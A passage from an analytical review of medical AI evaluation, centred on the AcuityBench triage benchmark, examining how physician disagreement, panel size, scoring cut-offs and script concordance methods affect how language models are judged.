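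Other researchers have included human baselines. In *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED*, five physicians reviewed emergency department cases, and their average agreement with one another was 0.78 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement. The weakest model's average agreement with the physicians was 0.31. Without the physicians' score, a reader couldn't tell how much of the model's score reflected the difficulty of the task.

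*General-purpose and medically adapted large language models versus oncologist consensus* measures how much experts disagree when they rate online videos about immunotherapy, which gives a baseline for judging models. On DISCERN, a questionnaire for judging the quality of health information, the experts' ratings differed from each other by an average of 6.51 points. ChatGPT-5.5 differed from the experts' consensus by 4.65 points, and Gemini by 16.11. Gemini's errors therefore go far beyond ordinary differences of opinion. ChatGPT-5.5's smaller gap doesn't prove that it is better than an expert, because a consensus averages out some individual quirks and is easier to match than one person's ratings.

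### Explaining what the physicians disagreed about

A clinician who can't settle a disputed case can still say what the answer depends on. Linzmayer and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.4 could do the same. They gave it each ambiguous case with all the physicians' votes and asked it to identify the question that separated the competing answers, then choose one level.

An emergency physician from outside the panel reviewed 20 of the results. For each one, the physician saw the case and the votes, chose a level, and wrote down the source of the uncertainty. The physician then saw GPT-5.4's account, without being told where it came from, and rated how well it identified the deciding question. The average rating was 4.75 out of 5, and none was below 4. But the physician and GPT-5.4 chose the same level in only ten of the 20 cases.

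In the case of the bat in the doorway, GPT-5.4 and the physician both identified the possibility of contact as the deciding question, but GPT-5.4 chose the emergency department and the physician chose monitoring at home. In the case of a person with unequal pupils after a blow to the head, both saw that the answer depended on whether the difference was new, which could indicate bleeding, or had always been there. This time the physician chose the emergency department, and GPT-5.4 chose monitoring at home, which was also the panel's median answer.

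These examples show that two competent judges can agree on the question and still differ over how much risk to accept. Under an accuracy score, GPT-5.4 would be wrong on half the cases, even though it found the relevant uncertainty in all of them.

The ratings are nevertheless weak evidence that GPT-5.4 explains disagreements well. The test had one reviewer and no explanations by physicians or weaker models for comparison, so it is unclear how hard it was to earn a high rating. GPT-5.4 also wrote much more than the physician did. For one case the physician wrote only "Withdrawal risk", while GPT-5.4 listed current symptoms, previous seizures, and the amount and timing of the person's drinking. A long list of relevant facts is likely to include the decisive one. When the physician did give a 4, it was usually because GPT-5.4 had considered too few possible causes.

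The 20 cases were also unusual, because in each one the physicians' votes ran from A to D and GPT-5.4 chose a different level with the votes than it had without them. Only these 20 of the 217 cases met both conditions, and the reviewer saw all of them. The results don't show how well GPT-5.4 would explain an ordinary disagreement between B and D, or a case where it kept its original answer.

#### What the votes did to the model's answers

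After seeing the votes, GPT-5.4 changed its answer on 70 of the 217 cases, choosing a less urgent level on 39 and a more urgent one on 31. In 77 of the 165 cases where a single level received the most votes, the model did not choose that level.

It is unclear how many of these changes the votes caused, because the researchers also changed how they collected the answers. Earlier, they took the most common of five answers and didn't ask for reasoning. Later, they took a single answer at a temperature of zero, after instructing the model to reason about the case. Some answers would probably have changed even without the votes.

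Telling a model that experts disagree might also lead it to find uncertainty where there is none. To test this, Linzmayer and colleagues took 40 consensus cases on which the physicians were unanimous, half labelled A and half labelled D. They attached votes copied from ambiguous cases, always including the correct level, and presented them to GPT-5.4 as real. The model kept the original label on 18 of the 20 non-urgent cases and 14 of the 20 emergencies. It moved five of the other six emergencies to an appointment within two days and one to monitoring at home.

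The researchers conclude that GPT-5.4 relied mainly on the facts of the case. Most of its answers were correct despite the false votes, but it missed six of the 20 emergencies, which is worrying. Without the votes, GPT-5.4 had under-triaged 8.5% of all the clear cases, or about 45. Even if all of those were emergencies, it would have missed at most 17% of emergencies, compared with 30% here. The difference could be chance in such a small sample, and these 20 emergencies may have been harder than average. Running the same 40 cases without the votes would have shown how much harm the false votes did.

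Keeping the correct label also doesn't mean that the explanation was sound. The instructions required GPT-5.4 to describe an uncertainty in every case, even when all five physicians had agreed. Nobody rated the descriptions for those unanimous cases. If the outside physician had given them high marks too, the average of 4.75 on the real disagreements would mean much less.

### Giving partial credit

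Medical educators faced a similar scoring problem long before language models, because experienced doctors often interpret the same finding differently. Their solution, the script concordance test, measures how a new fact changes someone's judgment. *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. A 63-year-old woman has weakness on her left side, and the examinee is considering a brain abscess. The examinee then learns that she had dental work a month ago and rates how this affects the diagnosis, from −2 (ruled out or almost ruled out) through 0 (no effect) to +2 (certain or almost certain).

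A panel of experts answers the same questions. As *Script Concordance Test in Pharmacology* explains, there is no single best answer, and the credit for each answer depends on how many panel members chose it. The usual formula is

credit for an answer = nₖ / nₘₐₓ

where nₖ is the number of experts who gave that answer and nₘₐₓ is the number who gave the most common one. Suppose that nine of 15 experts choose +1, four choose 0 and two choose +2. An examinee gets full credit for +1, 0.44 for 0, 0.22 for +2 and nothing for a negative rating. The test score is the average credit, expressed as a percentage.

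For triage votes of A, B, C, C and D, this formula would give a model full credit for C and half credit for any other answer. A model that always answered C would score 100%. One that varied its answers in proportion to the votes would average only 70%, but it would do better on JSD.

Experts therefore don't score 100% on these tests. In *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009), specialists averaged 76.7%, trainee specialists 71.2% and medical students 51.6%. That ordering is evidence that the test measures something doctors acquire with experience.

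#### How models have done

In their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, McCoy and colleagues turned the method into a benchmark for language models, with 750 questions from ten sets of tests. The human comparison data came from 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. Of the first four models tested, GPT-4o scored highest, at 63.6%.

The full study appeared in the journal NEJM AI in 2025 and tested ten models. OpenAI's o3 led with 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o with 63.9%, while DeepSeek R1 scored 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%, according to *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, PcMED Project's summary of the study. The models matched or beat the students on several of the tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. All these models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models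 can do.

Models trained to reason at length chose −2 and +2 too often, and they failed to recognise when a new fact should make no difference. McCoy and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence. It resembles the AcuityBench finding that models' answers are too concentrated, but the evidence here comes from the models' ratings of a clue's strength, not from asking the same question five times.

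Models may lose some of the credit because of how they use the scale. In the three tests that Lubarsky and colleagues examined, the experts chose −2 or +2 for only 18% to 32% of their answers. A model that correctly judges a diagnosis to be more likely, but answers +2 where most experts answer +1, can lose most of the credit. Researchers could check this by rescoring the answers as "less likely", "no change" or "more likely". If the models then scored as well as the physicians, their mistake would be in how much they changed the likelihood, not in which direction.

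#### Known weaknesses

The best-known criticism of script concordance testing is that an examinee can get a respectable score without thinking. Lubarsky and colleagues calculated that answering 0 to every question would score 52.2% on the radiation oncology test, slightly above the medical students' average. On the other two tests it would score 53.2% and 51.7%, well below the examinees' averages of about 68% but far above the 36% and 43% expected from random guessing. Lineberry and colleagues had earlier reanalyzed another test and found that answering 0 every time would beat most examinees, though that test had a panel of only eight.

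Answering 0 every time works because 0 was the experts' most common answer to about a quarter of the questions, and some experts chose it on many of the others. Test designers can counter this strategy by removing the questions where 0 was the most common answer. Removing all 22 of them from the radiation oncology test reduced the strategy's score to 27.7%. But those questions test whether someone can recognise irrelevant information, which McCoy and colleagues found the models did poorly. Benchmark builders would do better to keep the questions and publish the score for each constant answer. Readers would also want these scores for AcuityBench.

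Small panels can also make scores unreliable. Lubarsky and colleagues cite earlier research that important exams need at least 15 experts for stable scores, and that reliability suffers badly with fewer than ten. With a panel of five, one changed vote can turn half credit into full credit. AcuityBench would need panels three times as large to reach the 15-expert minimum.

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar kind of question with a much smaller panel. In its 194 cases, based on real emergency department records, the model revises the likelihood of several diagnoses as test results and other findings arrive. Two physicians answered independently and a third settled their disagreements, so each question has one reference answer. The first two gave the same rating only 52.6% of the time. Mehandru and colleagues sensibly use this rate as the standard for models, which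 should agree with a physician at least as often as another physician does. But the final answer key doesn't show which ratings the physicians disagreed on.

Even a large panel can't show that its most common answer is right. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, which scored participants against 13 geriatricians, acknowledges that its scores reflect agreement with expert opinion rather than with an external standard. *Validation of undergraduate medical student script concordance test (SCT) scores* (Goos, Schubach and colleagues, 2016) notes that researchers have proposed several scoring methods, which reflect different views of what the test should measure. A method could, for example, give full credit only for the most common answer, or give more credit to answers close to it. The choice of method matters much more when experts disagree than when they agree.

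### What a model should do on a disputed case

If a model is scored by comparing its repeated answers with the panel's votes, a perfect model would vary its advice at random. When three physicians in five would send a patient to the emergency department and two would recommend monitoring at home, the model should choose the emergency department three times in five. This variation has some merit because a consistent mistake by a model that thousands of people consult affects all of them, whereas doctors who disagree don't all make the same mistake.

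For the individual patient, though, random variation is hard to defend. A patient could get opposite advice by asking the same question twice, and one who asked only once wouldn't know that. The physicians on the panel weren't answering at random either. Each may have been confident and might give the same answer again.

Random variation also does not reduce the expected harm. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of needing the emergency department, and missing an emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit. If an unnecessary visit counts as 1 unit of harm, sending every such patient causes an average of 0.8 units per patient, and keeping them all at home causes 2. Sending 40% of them at random causes 1.52. The average harm from a random mixture always falls between those of the two consistent policies, so mixing can never beat the better one. Mixing limits the damage if a developer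 has chosen the wrong policy, but it gives some patients advice that the developer believes is worse.

A consistent recommendation that states the doubt is better for most patients. In the bat case, a good reply would ask the woman whether the bat could have touched her and tell her what to do if so. She may know the answer, though the physicians on the panel did not. The recommendation should still come first, because a reader could easily mistake a milder opening suggestion for reassurance.

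Variation across repeated answers can still be a useful warning sign. If a model's answers vary more on cases that divide physicians, a health service could ask it the same question several times, out of the patient's view, and refer cases with inconsistent answers to a clinician. This only works if the model answers consistently on settled cases, which is another reason to measure variation on both subsets.

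Researchers could also test a model's advice separately from its predictions of expert opinion. The model would first advise the patient, then estimate what percentage of emergency physicians would choose each level. Researchers could use JSD or W-1 to compare the estimate with the panel's votes, without penalising the model for consistent advice. Stated percentages would also remove the noise from sampling the model. In the earlier example of an even split between two levels, a perfect model's average JSD would fall from 0.063 to about 0.032, and the remaining divergence would come from the panel having only five votes.

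The estimates would need testing on consensus cases too, since a model could do fairly well on the disputed ones by predicting disagreement every time. They also wouldn't show which option a model tends to choose when it has to pick one, which may matter most to its users. In an interview with The Gateway, McCoy described plans to test models' tendencies, such as how aggressively they order tests and how they weigh a patient's risk of death against the risk of disability. An equivalent test for disputed triage cases would measure how many unnecessary emergency visits a model will recommend to avoid missing one emergency. Physicians differ on this too, but if a developer publishes the result, hospitals and patients can object to it.

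## Whether physician disagreement marks clinical uncertainty

Two physicians can agree on every medical question in a case and still vote differently because one would accept more unnecessary hospital visits to avoid missing an emergency. Linzmayer and colleagues describe the ambiguous subset as cases where "physician judgment is split because of clinical uncertainty", but they measured only the split, not its cause. If the physicians disagreed for another reason, a model that matches the spread of their votes may only be reproducing their attitudes to risk, or their mistakes.

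### What can divide a panel

| Cause | Example in triage | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The post doesn't mention whether the bat could have touched the woman | Asking her |
| Unsettled medicine | Nobody knows whether patients like this one do better in hospital | New research |
| Different tolerance for risk | Two physicians put the chance of an emergency at 5%, but only one thinks that justifies a hospital visit | An agreed threshold |
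| Unclear instructions | A patient should see a doctor in about five days, which falls between "24–48 hours" and "weeks" | Better-defined levels |
| Inconsistency | The same physician would choose a different level next month | Repeat votes |

More facts about the case would remove uncertainty caused by missing information (*reducible uncertainty*), but not uncertainty caused by unsettled medicine (*irreducible uncertainty*). The other causes can make physicians disagree even when each has little doubt about the patient.

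These causes also interact. Suppose a physician thinks that missing an emergency is r times as bad as an unnecessary hospital visit. Sending the patient to hospital then does less harm on average if the chance of an emergency is above

1/(1 + r)

This threshold is about 9% for a physician with r = 10 and 2% for one with r = 50. If a vague post leads both to estimate the chance at 5%, they will disagree. One more fact might raise the chance to 50% or lower it to 0.5%, and they would then agree without either changing their attitude to risk. Missing information therefore divides panels partly by leaving the estimated chance in the range where physicians' votes depend on their attitudes to risk.

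### Missing information in HealthBench

HealthBench's developers attributed physicians' disagreements to similar causes, including ambiguous conversations, differences in risk tolerance and different readings of the instructions. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to measure how much some of these causes contribute. They analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 items, each pairing a model's response with a criterion, and found an overall disagreement rate of 22.5%.

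For 8,526 of these items, physicians had separately tagged the conversation by the kind of uncertainty it contained:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Items | Disagreement | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

The odds that physicians disagreed were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded. When the only uncertainty was in medicine itself, the odds were almost the same as when there was no uncertainty. Another set of tags, covering 3,230 items, recorded whether the conversation gave enough context. Physicians disagreed on 35.3% of the items without enough context and 25.8% of the others.

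Missing information may account for a substantial amount of disagreement, even though the uncertainty tags explain only about 3% of the variation. If better-written conversations brought disagreement on the "reducible" items down to 13.2%, physicians would disagree on about 1,130 of these items instead of 1,640, a reduction of almost a third. This assumes that missing information caused all the extra disagreement on these items, which may not be true, because the comparison didn't adjust for which criterion the physicians were applying, and some criteria may be harder to judge than others.

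The result for irreducible uncertainty is harder to apply to triage. HealthBench physicians judged whether a response met a criterion, not what care a patient needed. If the evidence on a treatment is unsettled, physicians can easily agree that a response was right to say so. AcuityBench physicians facing the same uncertainty have to choose a level of care, and they may choose differently. Irreducible uncertainty could therefore divide a triage panel even though it had no visible effect on disagreement in HealthBench.

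Another limitation is that 94.1% of the items had only two graders. Two physicians will agree half the time on a question that splits the profession evenly, which means many disputed items must look settled.

### What the 81.8% contains

Borgohain and Mariathas also divided the variation in the physicians' marks by source. The criterion accounted for 15.8% and the identity of the physician for 2.4%. They call the remaining 81.8% the case-level residual.

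The 2.4% shows that few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. Seven had unusual marking patterns, but removing their votes lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. A benchmark builder would therefore do little to reduce disagreement by looking for a few bad graders.

The 81.8% is the unexplained share of all variation in the physicians' marks, not just of their disagreement. Marks also vary because some responses are better than others. The residual would have been large even if physicians had always agreed, because the analysis had no separate term for the quality of each response.

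The published figures allow a rough correction. The marks have a total variance of 0.181, of which 0.148 is residual. The probability that two yes-or-no marks differ is twice their variance, so a 22% disagreement rate between pairs of physicians corresponds to a variance of about 0.11. Subtracting the small part due to generally strict or lenient physicians leaves about 0.106, or 72% of the residual. The other 28% comes from differences between responses that the physicians agreed about.

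The remaining disagreement could come from physicians who hold stable views of certain kinds of cases that their colleagues don't share, or from physicians who answer differently from one day to the next. No HealthBench physician judged the same item twice, so the data can't separate the two. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that day-to-day inconsistency could make up 20–40% of the remaining disagreement, but they base this on a study of pathologists.

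They also tried to predict which items would cause disagreement. Their model ranked a disputed item above an undisputed one 58% of the time when it used simple features, such as response length, and did no better than chance when it used numerical representations of the full text. Raghu and colleagues reached 78% with retinal photographs. Disagreement about conversations may be more random, or these methods may miss the details that divide physicians.

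### The most disputed AcuityBench cases

AcuityBench offers some direct evidence about triage. All 20 of the GPT-5.4 explanations that the outside emergency physician rated highly identified missing facts that a few questions, an examination or a test could supply. For a person with a swollen lip, the missing fact was whether the tongue or throat was swelling too. For someone with a piece of candy stuck in the throat, it was whether they could still swallow liquids.

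This evidence is weaker than it looks because GPT-5.4 was instructed to say what information would resolve the disagreement. The physician's own notes, which were written before the physician saw the model's, are more informative. Most list competing explanations, such as a muscular or a cardiac cause for chest pain. The physician complains directly of missing data in only one, but doctors usually decide between such explanations by asking more questions or running tests. None of the notes mentions a dispute over what the medical evidence shows. This fits the HealthBench result and is more striking because the builders had already excluded many cases with too little information.

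Missing facts can't be the whole explanation, because the physician and GPT-5.4 usually named the same clinical question but chose different levels in half the cases. The physician also doesn't seem to have been consistently more or less cautious than the panel. For a headache that might have been a bleed, and for unequal pupils after a head injury, the panel's median was "monitor at home" and the physician chose the emergency department. For the bat and for an infant with a cough, the panel's median was at least "within one or two days" and the physician chose "monitor at home".

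A generally cautious physician would have rated all four cases as more urgent than the panel did. This reviewer may have judged each danger differently, or might have answered differently on another day. One reviewer and 20 extreme cases are too few to tell which, and the more ordinary disputes in the ambiguous subset could have other causes.

### How often physicians disagree with themselves

Pathologists can differ widely from their own earlier diagnoses. For *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (2017), Jackson and colleagues had pathologists from eight US states read the same 60 breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart. According to *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, the pathologists repeated their diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer but only 53% of the time for atypia. In the study by Elmore and colleagues, pathologists matched the experts'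 diagnosis of atypia 48% of the time. The two measures differ, but they suggest that much of the disagreement over atypia would remain even if every pathologist had the same training and standards.

Clinicians also grade triage cases inconsistently. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung et al., 2026) tested an AI agent that sorts home readings of blood pressure, blood oxygen and weight into four levels of urgency. For comparison, three physicians and three nurse practitioners graded the same kind of readings. Pairs of clinicians gave a reading the same grade 59.7% of the time. When clinicians regraded 20 readings they had already graded, they matched their earlier grades 75.8% of the time on average, with individual rates from 55% to 95%.

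If these rates are comparable, two grades from the same clinician differed about 24% of the time and two grades from different clinicians about 40% of the time. Each clinician's own inconsistency could then produce up to 60% of the disagreement between clinicians. The share may be smaller, because each clinician graded the 20 readings five times and it is unclear from the paper whether a "match" required all five grades to be the same. If it did, two grades from the same clinician matched more than 75.8% of the time.

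Nobody has published a similar figure for AcuityBench. If its physicians were as inconsistent, a second vote by the same people would move many cases between the consensus and ambiguous subsets.

### When agreement hides doubt

Physicians can vote unanimously even when none of them is sure what is wrong with the patient. Suppose five physicians each think there is a 10% chance that a headache comes from bleeding in the brain. If they all consider that high enough to justify a hospital visit, all five will vote for the emergency department. It is fair to mark a model wrong for recommending home monitoring, because the decision is clear despite the uncertain diagnosis.

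Unanimity is more misleading when the physicians are unsure of the decision itself. If each of five physicians would choose the emergency department for a case 80% of the time and an appointment within weeks 20% of the time, all five would still choose the emergency department about 33% of the time. Under AcuityBench's rule, one vote for an appointment within weeks makes such a case ambiguous, so about a third of these cases would be labelled clear emergencies by chance.

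AcuityBench's boundary labels let a physician record doubt between neighbouring levels, but not between monitoring at home and going to hospital. That is often the choice when one unknown fact determines whether a problem is harmless or dangerous.

### When the panel agrees on the wrong answer

The study of skin lesions by Cino and colleagues shows that a majority of dermatologists can be wrong. The dermatologists reached a majority diagnosis for 152 of the 190 hard images, and 107 of those diagnoses contradicted the reference label, which was probably based on a biopsy in most cases. The majority mistook 18 of 58 melanomas for ordinary moles and failed to recognise any of the 14 basal cell carcinomas, a common form of skin cancer.

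The dermatologists agreed less on these images, which gave some warning that the cases were difficult. But anyone who accepted every majority diagnosis would have ignored that warning in 107 cases. Requiring more than a majority would probably have excluded some of them. Cino and colleagues don't report how many of the wrong diagnoses were unanimous, so we can't tell from their results how often a closely agreeing panel is wrong.

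Poor photographs explain some of the errors. The dermatologists had trouble with 18 of the 270 images because of blur or other quality problems, and such problems were more common among the hard images. In a clinic, they could have examined the patient, felt the lesion and asked how it had changed. A panel that agrees on the wrong answer may therefore be missing information without realising it.

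In the home-monitoring study, Kim and colleagues picked 17 readings that the AI agent had graded at least two levels more urgent than a majority of the clinicians had. Two other physicians graded these readings again and then settled their differences. In all 17 cases, their final grade was more urgent than the original majority's.

The two physicians had read the agent's reasoning before grading, which may have persuaded them, so their grades are weaker evidence against the majority than they first appear. All the researchers are affiliated with the company that built the agent, and they didn't arrange a similar review of cases in which the agent had recommended less urgent care than the clinicians. They also had no information on what happened to the patients. The result shows that physicians can change their minds when they see an argument for more urgent care, but not that the new grades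 were right.

*Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and Shetty, 2021) compared single readers, majority votes and panel discussion on 1,100 chest X-rays to find which method gave the most reproducible labels. Reproducible labels are useful but can still be wrong, because a second panel with the same training can repeat the first panel's mistakes.

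*Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (Chen, Mermel and Liu) argues that researchers without a proper reference standard should report "agreement" with the comparison method and avoid claims of accuracy. Under this rule, AcuityBench's exact-match score on panel-rated cases measures agreement with emergency physicians. The score is still useful, since most patients would welcome advice that emergency physicians agree on.

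To check whether that advice is right, a benchmark builder could take old medical records, show the panel only what the patient first reported, and compare the votes with what happened next. A single outcome wouldn't settle a case, because someone with chest pain may be right to go to hospital even if every test comes back normal. But if the whole panel voted to keep a group of patients at home and one in ten of them needed hospital treatment within days, the panel's standard would be too lenient. AcuityBench can't be used for this test because its cases don't include follow-up.

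### Letting physicians say they don't know

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) recorded individual doubt separately from disagreement in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*. They used MedQADE, a set of 3,800 exam-style questions with five AI-written answers to each. Ten physicians could mark an answer correct or incorrect, or abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge it confidently. Eight of the ten worked in neurology departments, so many of the questions were outside their specialty.

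The median physician abstained on 2.7% of the answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of the answers to the hardest. We should expect some of this increase because the same physicians rated the difficulty, and someone who can't judge an answer will probably call the question hard. Physicians also differed greatly in how often they abstained. On the hardest questions, a quarter abstained on less than about 7% of answers and another quarter on more than about 41%.

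Allowing physicians to abstain lets a researcher tell uncertainty apart from agreement and disagreement. If five physicians mark an answer correct and five abstain, nobody has disagreed, but half the panel has said it doesn't know. If the five who abstained had been forced to vote, they would have had to guess, and their guesses might have created a false consensus or a false dispute.

MedQADE keeps abstentions in its data but sets the reference label by a majority of the remaining votes. Most questions started with only two physicians, so if one abstained, the other could set the label alone. Cino and colleagues also left out the dermatologists' uncertain answers. In both studies, excluding physicians' doubts could make a label look more secure. Requiring a minimum number of confident votes before a case can join the consensus subset would be a simple safeguard.

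A triage benchmark would also need separate abstain options for physicians who lack expertise and those who lack information about the patient. MedQADE offered only the first. An emergency physician may understand rabies well but still not know whether the bat touched the patient. Resolving that doubt requires asking the patient, whereas a lack of expertise requires a specialist.

Replacing the physicians with AI models would lose most of this information. Of the nine models that Philipp and colleagues tested as graders, seven abstained on at most 0.51% of answers. The two that agreed most closely with the physicians never abstained.

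### What further ratings would add

Repeat ratings would be the most useful addition to AcuityBench. The same five physicians could rate 50 ambiguous and 50 consensus cases again several weeks later, without seeing their earlier votes. This would take 500 ratings, about 15% of the number originally collected. If physicians contradicted themselves almost as often as they contradicted each other, most of the disagreement would be due to inconsistency. If they nearly always repeated their votes, the disagreement would reflect stable differences in knowledge, judgment or attitudes to risk.

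Confidence ratings could help separate those stable differences. Asking "How sure are you?" would reveal unanimous panels whose members had doubts, but the answers would mix doubt about the patient with doubt about the best decision. It would be better to ask each physician for two numbers: the chance that this person needs emergency care, and the lowest chance at which they would send someone to hospital. Different estimates would show that the physicians disagree about the patient, while a difference only in the thresholds would show that they disagree about how much risk to accept.

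These numbers would be rough. MedQADE's physicians agreed much less about how difficult a question was (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21) than about whether an answer was correct (0.60), and they might differ just as much in how they use a confidence scale. Comparing each physician's confidence on a case with that physician's average would remove some of this variation.

Physicians could also give reasons for their votes. AcuityBench's survey had an optional box for notes, but Linzmayer and colleagues don't report an analysis of what the physicians wrote. A short required question about whether the main difficulty was a missing fact, conflicting evidence, a close decision about risk or the wording of the levels would be easier to analyse. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend something similar for HealthBench, with physicians marking the responses and criteria for which they lacked information. Reasons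 wouldn't reveal every problem. A physician who had misread a post wouldn't know to report it, though a repeat vote might reveal the mistake.

With this information, researchers could test models more fairly on the ambiguous cases. When physicians were missing a fact, a model should get credit for asking about it. When they disagreed about acceptable risk, the model should explain the choice to the patient. If they disagreed only because someone had misread the case, the benchmark's builders should correct the vote and grade the model against a single answer.

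## Checking how far the cut-off and the panel decide the results

Two models can swap places when a benchmark's builders move the cut-off, even if neither model changes a single answer. Suppose five physicians rate each of 600 cases. They are unanimous on 300. They split four to one on 100 cases and three to two on another 100, always between neighbouring levels, and their votes spread more widely on the last 100. The builders mark two models against the panel's median. The last two columns give each model's accuracy when the consensus subset includes that row and every row above it:

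| Panel's votes | Cases | Model X | Model Y | X, cumulative | Y, cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 300 | 92% | 88% | 92.0% | 88.0% |
| Four to one | 100 | 80% | 82% | 89.0% | 86.5% |
| Three to two | 100 | 60% | 70% | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| Wider spread | 100 | 45% | 55% | 76.8% | 78.5% |

A builder could accurately report any of three results, depending on which cases are included. X wins by 4 points on the unanimous cases alone, ties with Y on the first three rows, which AcuityBench's rule would include, and loses by 1.7 points on all cases.

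X gets 12 more answers right than Y on the unanimous cases. Y gets two more right than X on the four-to-one cases and ten more on the three-to-two cases, so they tie overall. On the three-to-two cases, the coin-toss model predicts that another physician would match the label only about 60% of the time, so Y may just be better at guessing the popular answer. A hospital that wants to avoid clear mistakes should prefer X, but should also ask for a bigger test, because X's 4-point lead on the 300 unanimous cases could be chance.

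Results from Rikhye and colleagues show a milder version of this in real data. On photographs taken in clinics, dermatologists led the image classifier by about 10 points when the panel was unanimous. Adding the cases on which two of the three panel members agreed reduces the lead to about 5 points. With all the cases included, the lead is between 2 and 4 points, depending on whether the groups are weighted by cases or by patients. The dermatologists stay ahead at every cut-off, but a benchmark builder could make their lead look large or negligible by choosing which cases to include.

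### What moving AcuityBench's cut-off would do

Linzmayer and colleagues don't explain why they chose 0.75 as the cut-off between the subsets, and they report no results for any other value. In their published sensitivity checks, they vary only the mix of cases, so the checks don't show how a different cut-off would change the results.

Small changes to the cut-off would mostly affect cases whose votes fall close to it. A cut-off of 0.5 would make a bigger difference, because it would send every three-to-two split between neighbouring levels to the ambiguous subset. A cut-off of 1.7 would too, because it would count cases as settled even when one physician's rating was two levels away from the other four.

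The published figures partly limit how much loosening the rule could change the results. The ambiguous subset contains 142 cases whose median is a single level. If all of them joined the 527 clear cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have to match the median on at least 32 more of the added cases than Claude Opus 4.7 to catch up, which seems unlikely. But GPT-5-mini leads GPT-5.4 by only about four cases, so those two could easily change places.

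Tightening the rule would give more weight to labels it was never applied to. The 213 clear cases that kept their original labels have no panel votes, so they would stay in the accuracy test at any cut-off. At levels A and D, they make up 189 of the 339 clear cases, or 56%. A cut-off of 0, which requires every pair of physicians to accept a level in common, would remove 45 of the panel-rated cases at those levels and raise that share to 64%.

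Other researchers could probably test this. Linzmayer and colleagues have released anonymous data and code for rebuilding the benchmark and rerunning every evaluation. One of those evaluations replaces individual physicians with a model, so the data presumably include each physician's votes. Anyone who wants the models' raw answers can request them from the team by email.

### How often five votes misplace a case

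A case's place also depends on which five physicians happened to rate it. Suppose a share q of all emergency physicians would choose a level two steps away from the level everyone else would choose. Two physicians drawn at random disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), and each disagreement has a squared distance of 4. If the whole profession voted, the average distance would therefore be

8q(1 − q)

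A panel of five puts the case in the ambiguous subset whenever its votes are not unanimous, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − q)⁵ − q⁵

| Share who would dissent by two levels | Average distance if everyone voted | Where the rule would then put the case | Chance that five physicians make it ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.38 | Consensus | 23% |
| 10% | 0.72 | Consensus | 41% |
| 20% | 1.28 | Ambiguous | 67% |
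| 30% | 1.68 | Ambiguous | 83% |

If 10% of physicians would dissent on a case that belongs in the consensus subset, it has a 41% chance of being placed in the ambiguous subset. If 20% would dissent on a case that belongs in the ambiguous subset, it has a 33% chance of being placed in the consensus subset.

A slightly larger panel makes the first problem worse. One dissenter among ten still produces an average distance of 0.8, and a panel of ten is more likely to include one. If 5% of physicians would dissent, the chance of misplacing the case rises from 23% with five physicians to 40% with ten. It falls to 4% only with about 50. A builder who enlarges the panel should therefore check that the rule still sorts cases as it did before.

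Now suppose physicians are evenly divided between an appointment within two days (C) and the emergency department (D), and each votes for a single level. The average distance among five votes is at most 0.6, so this case always falls in the consensus subset. Half of all possible panels would label it C and the other half D.

By comparison, when 10% of physicians would dissent by two levels, more than 99% of panels would reach the same median. The rule can therefore exclude a case whose label almost any panel would reproduce and keep one whose label is about equally likely to come out either way. This is defensible for setting aside cases where physicians' advice differs greatly, but it is a poor way to find the most reliable labels.

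### Who sits on the panel

AcuityBench's panels included only emergency physicians. Linzmayer and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians from other specialties could have set different thresholds, particularly for less urgent cases.

The physicians also share a workplace and are co-authors of the paper. The authorship is the smaller worry, because a single vote does little to help or hurt any model, but people who know a study's purpose may still vote differently. A benchmark builder could remove this doubt by recruiting some outside physicians without telling them the purpose.

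The most relevant evidence on specialties is an Irish study, *Clinician consensus on "Inappropriate" presentations to the Emergency Department* (Cummins, Barry and colleagues, 2023). A general practitioner (GP) and an emergency medicine consultant each reviewed the files of 306 emergency department patients and judged whether a GP could have managed the patient the same day or the next, which is close to the choice between levels C and D. The GP answered yes for 11% of the patients and the consultant for 38%. They agreed on 70%.

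The gap was smaller when the same study had a local GP and emergency consultant at each of the five hospitals review the files, at 32% for the GPs and 42% for the consultants. The larger gap is therefore weak evidence that emergency physicians in general are much more relaxed than family doctors. The national and local pairs also differed on which specialty judged more visits to be an inappropriate use of the emergency department. In the national pair it was the consultant (35% against 18%), while among the local pairs it was the GPs (45% against 28%).

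Emergency consultants also differed among themselves. The national pair disagreed about how appropriate the visit was in 136 files, and two more consultants rated these files on the same ten-point scale. The first consultant had rated 3% of the visits as appropriate, while the other two rated 34% and 23% as appropriate. The GP had rated 88% as appropriate, but the researchers exaggerated that contrast by picking files on which the GP and the first consultant disagreed.

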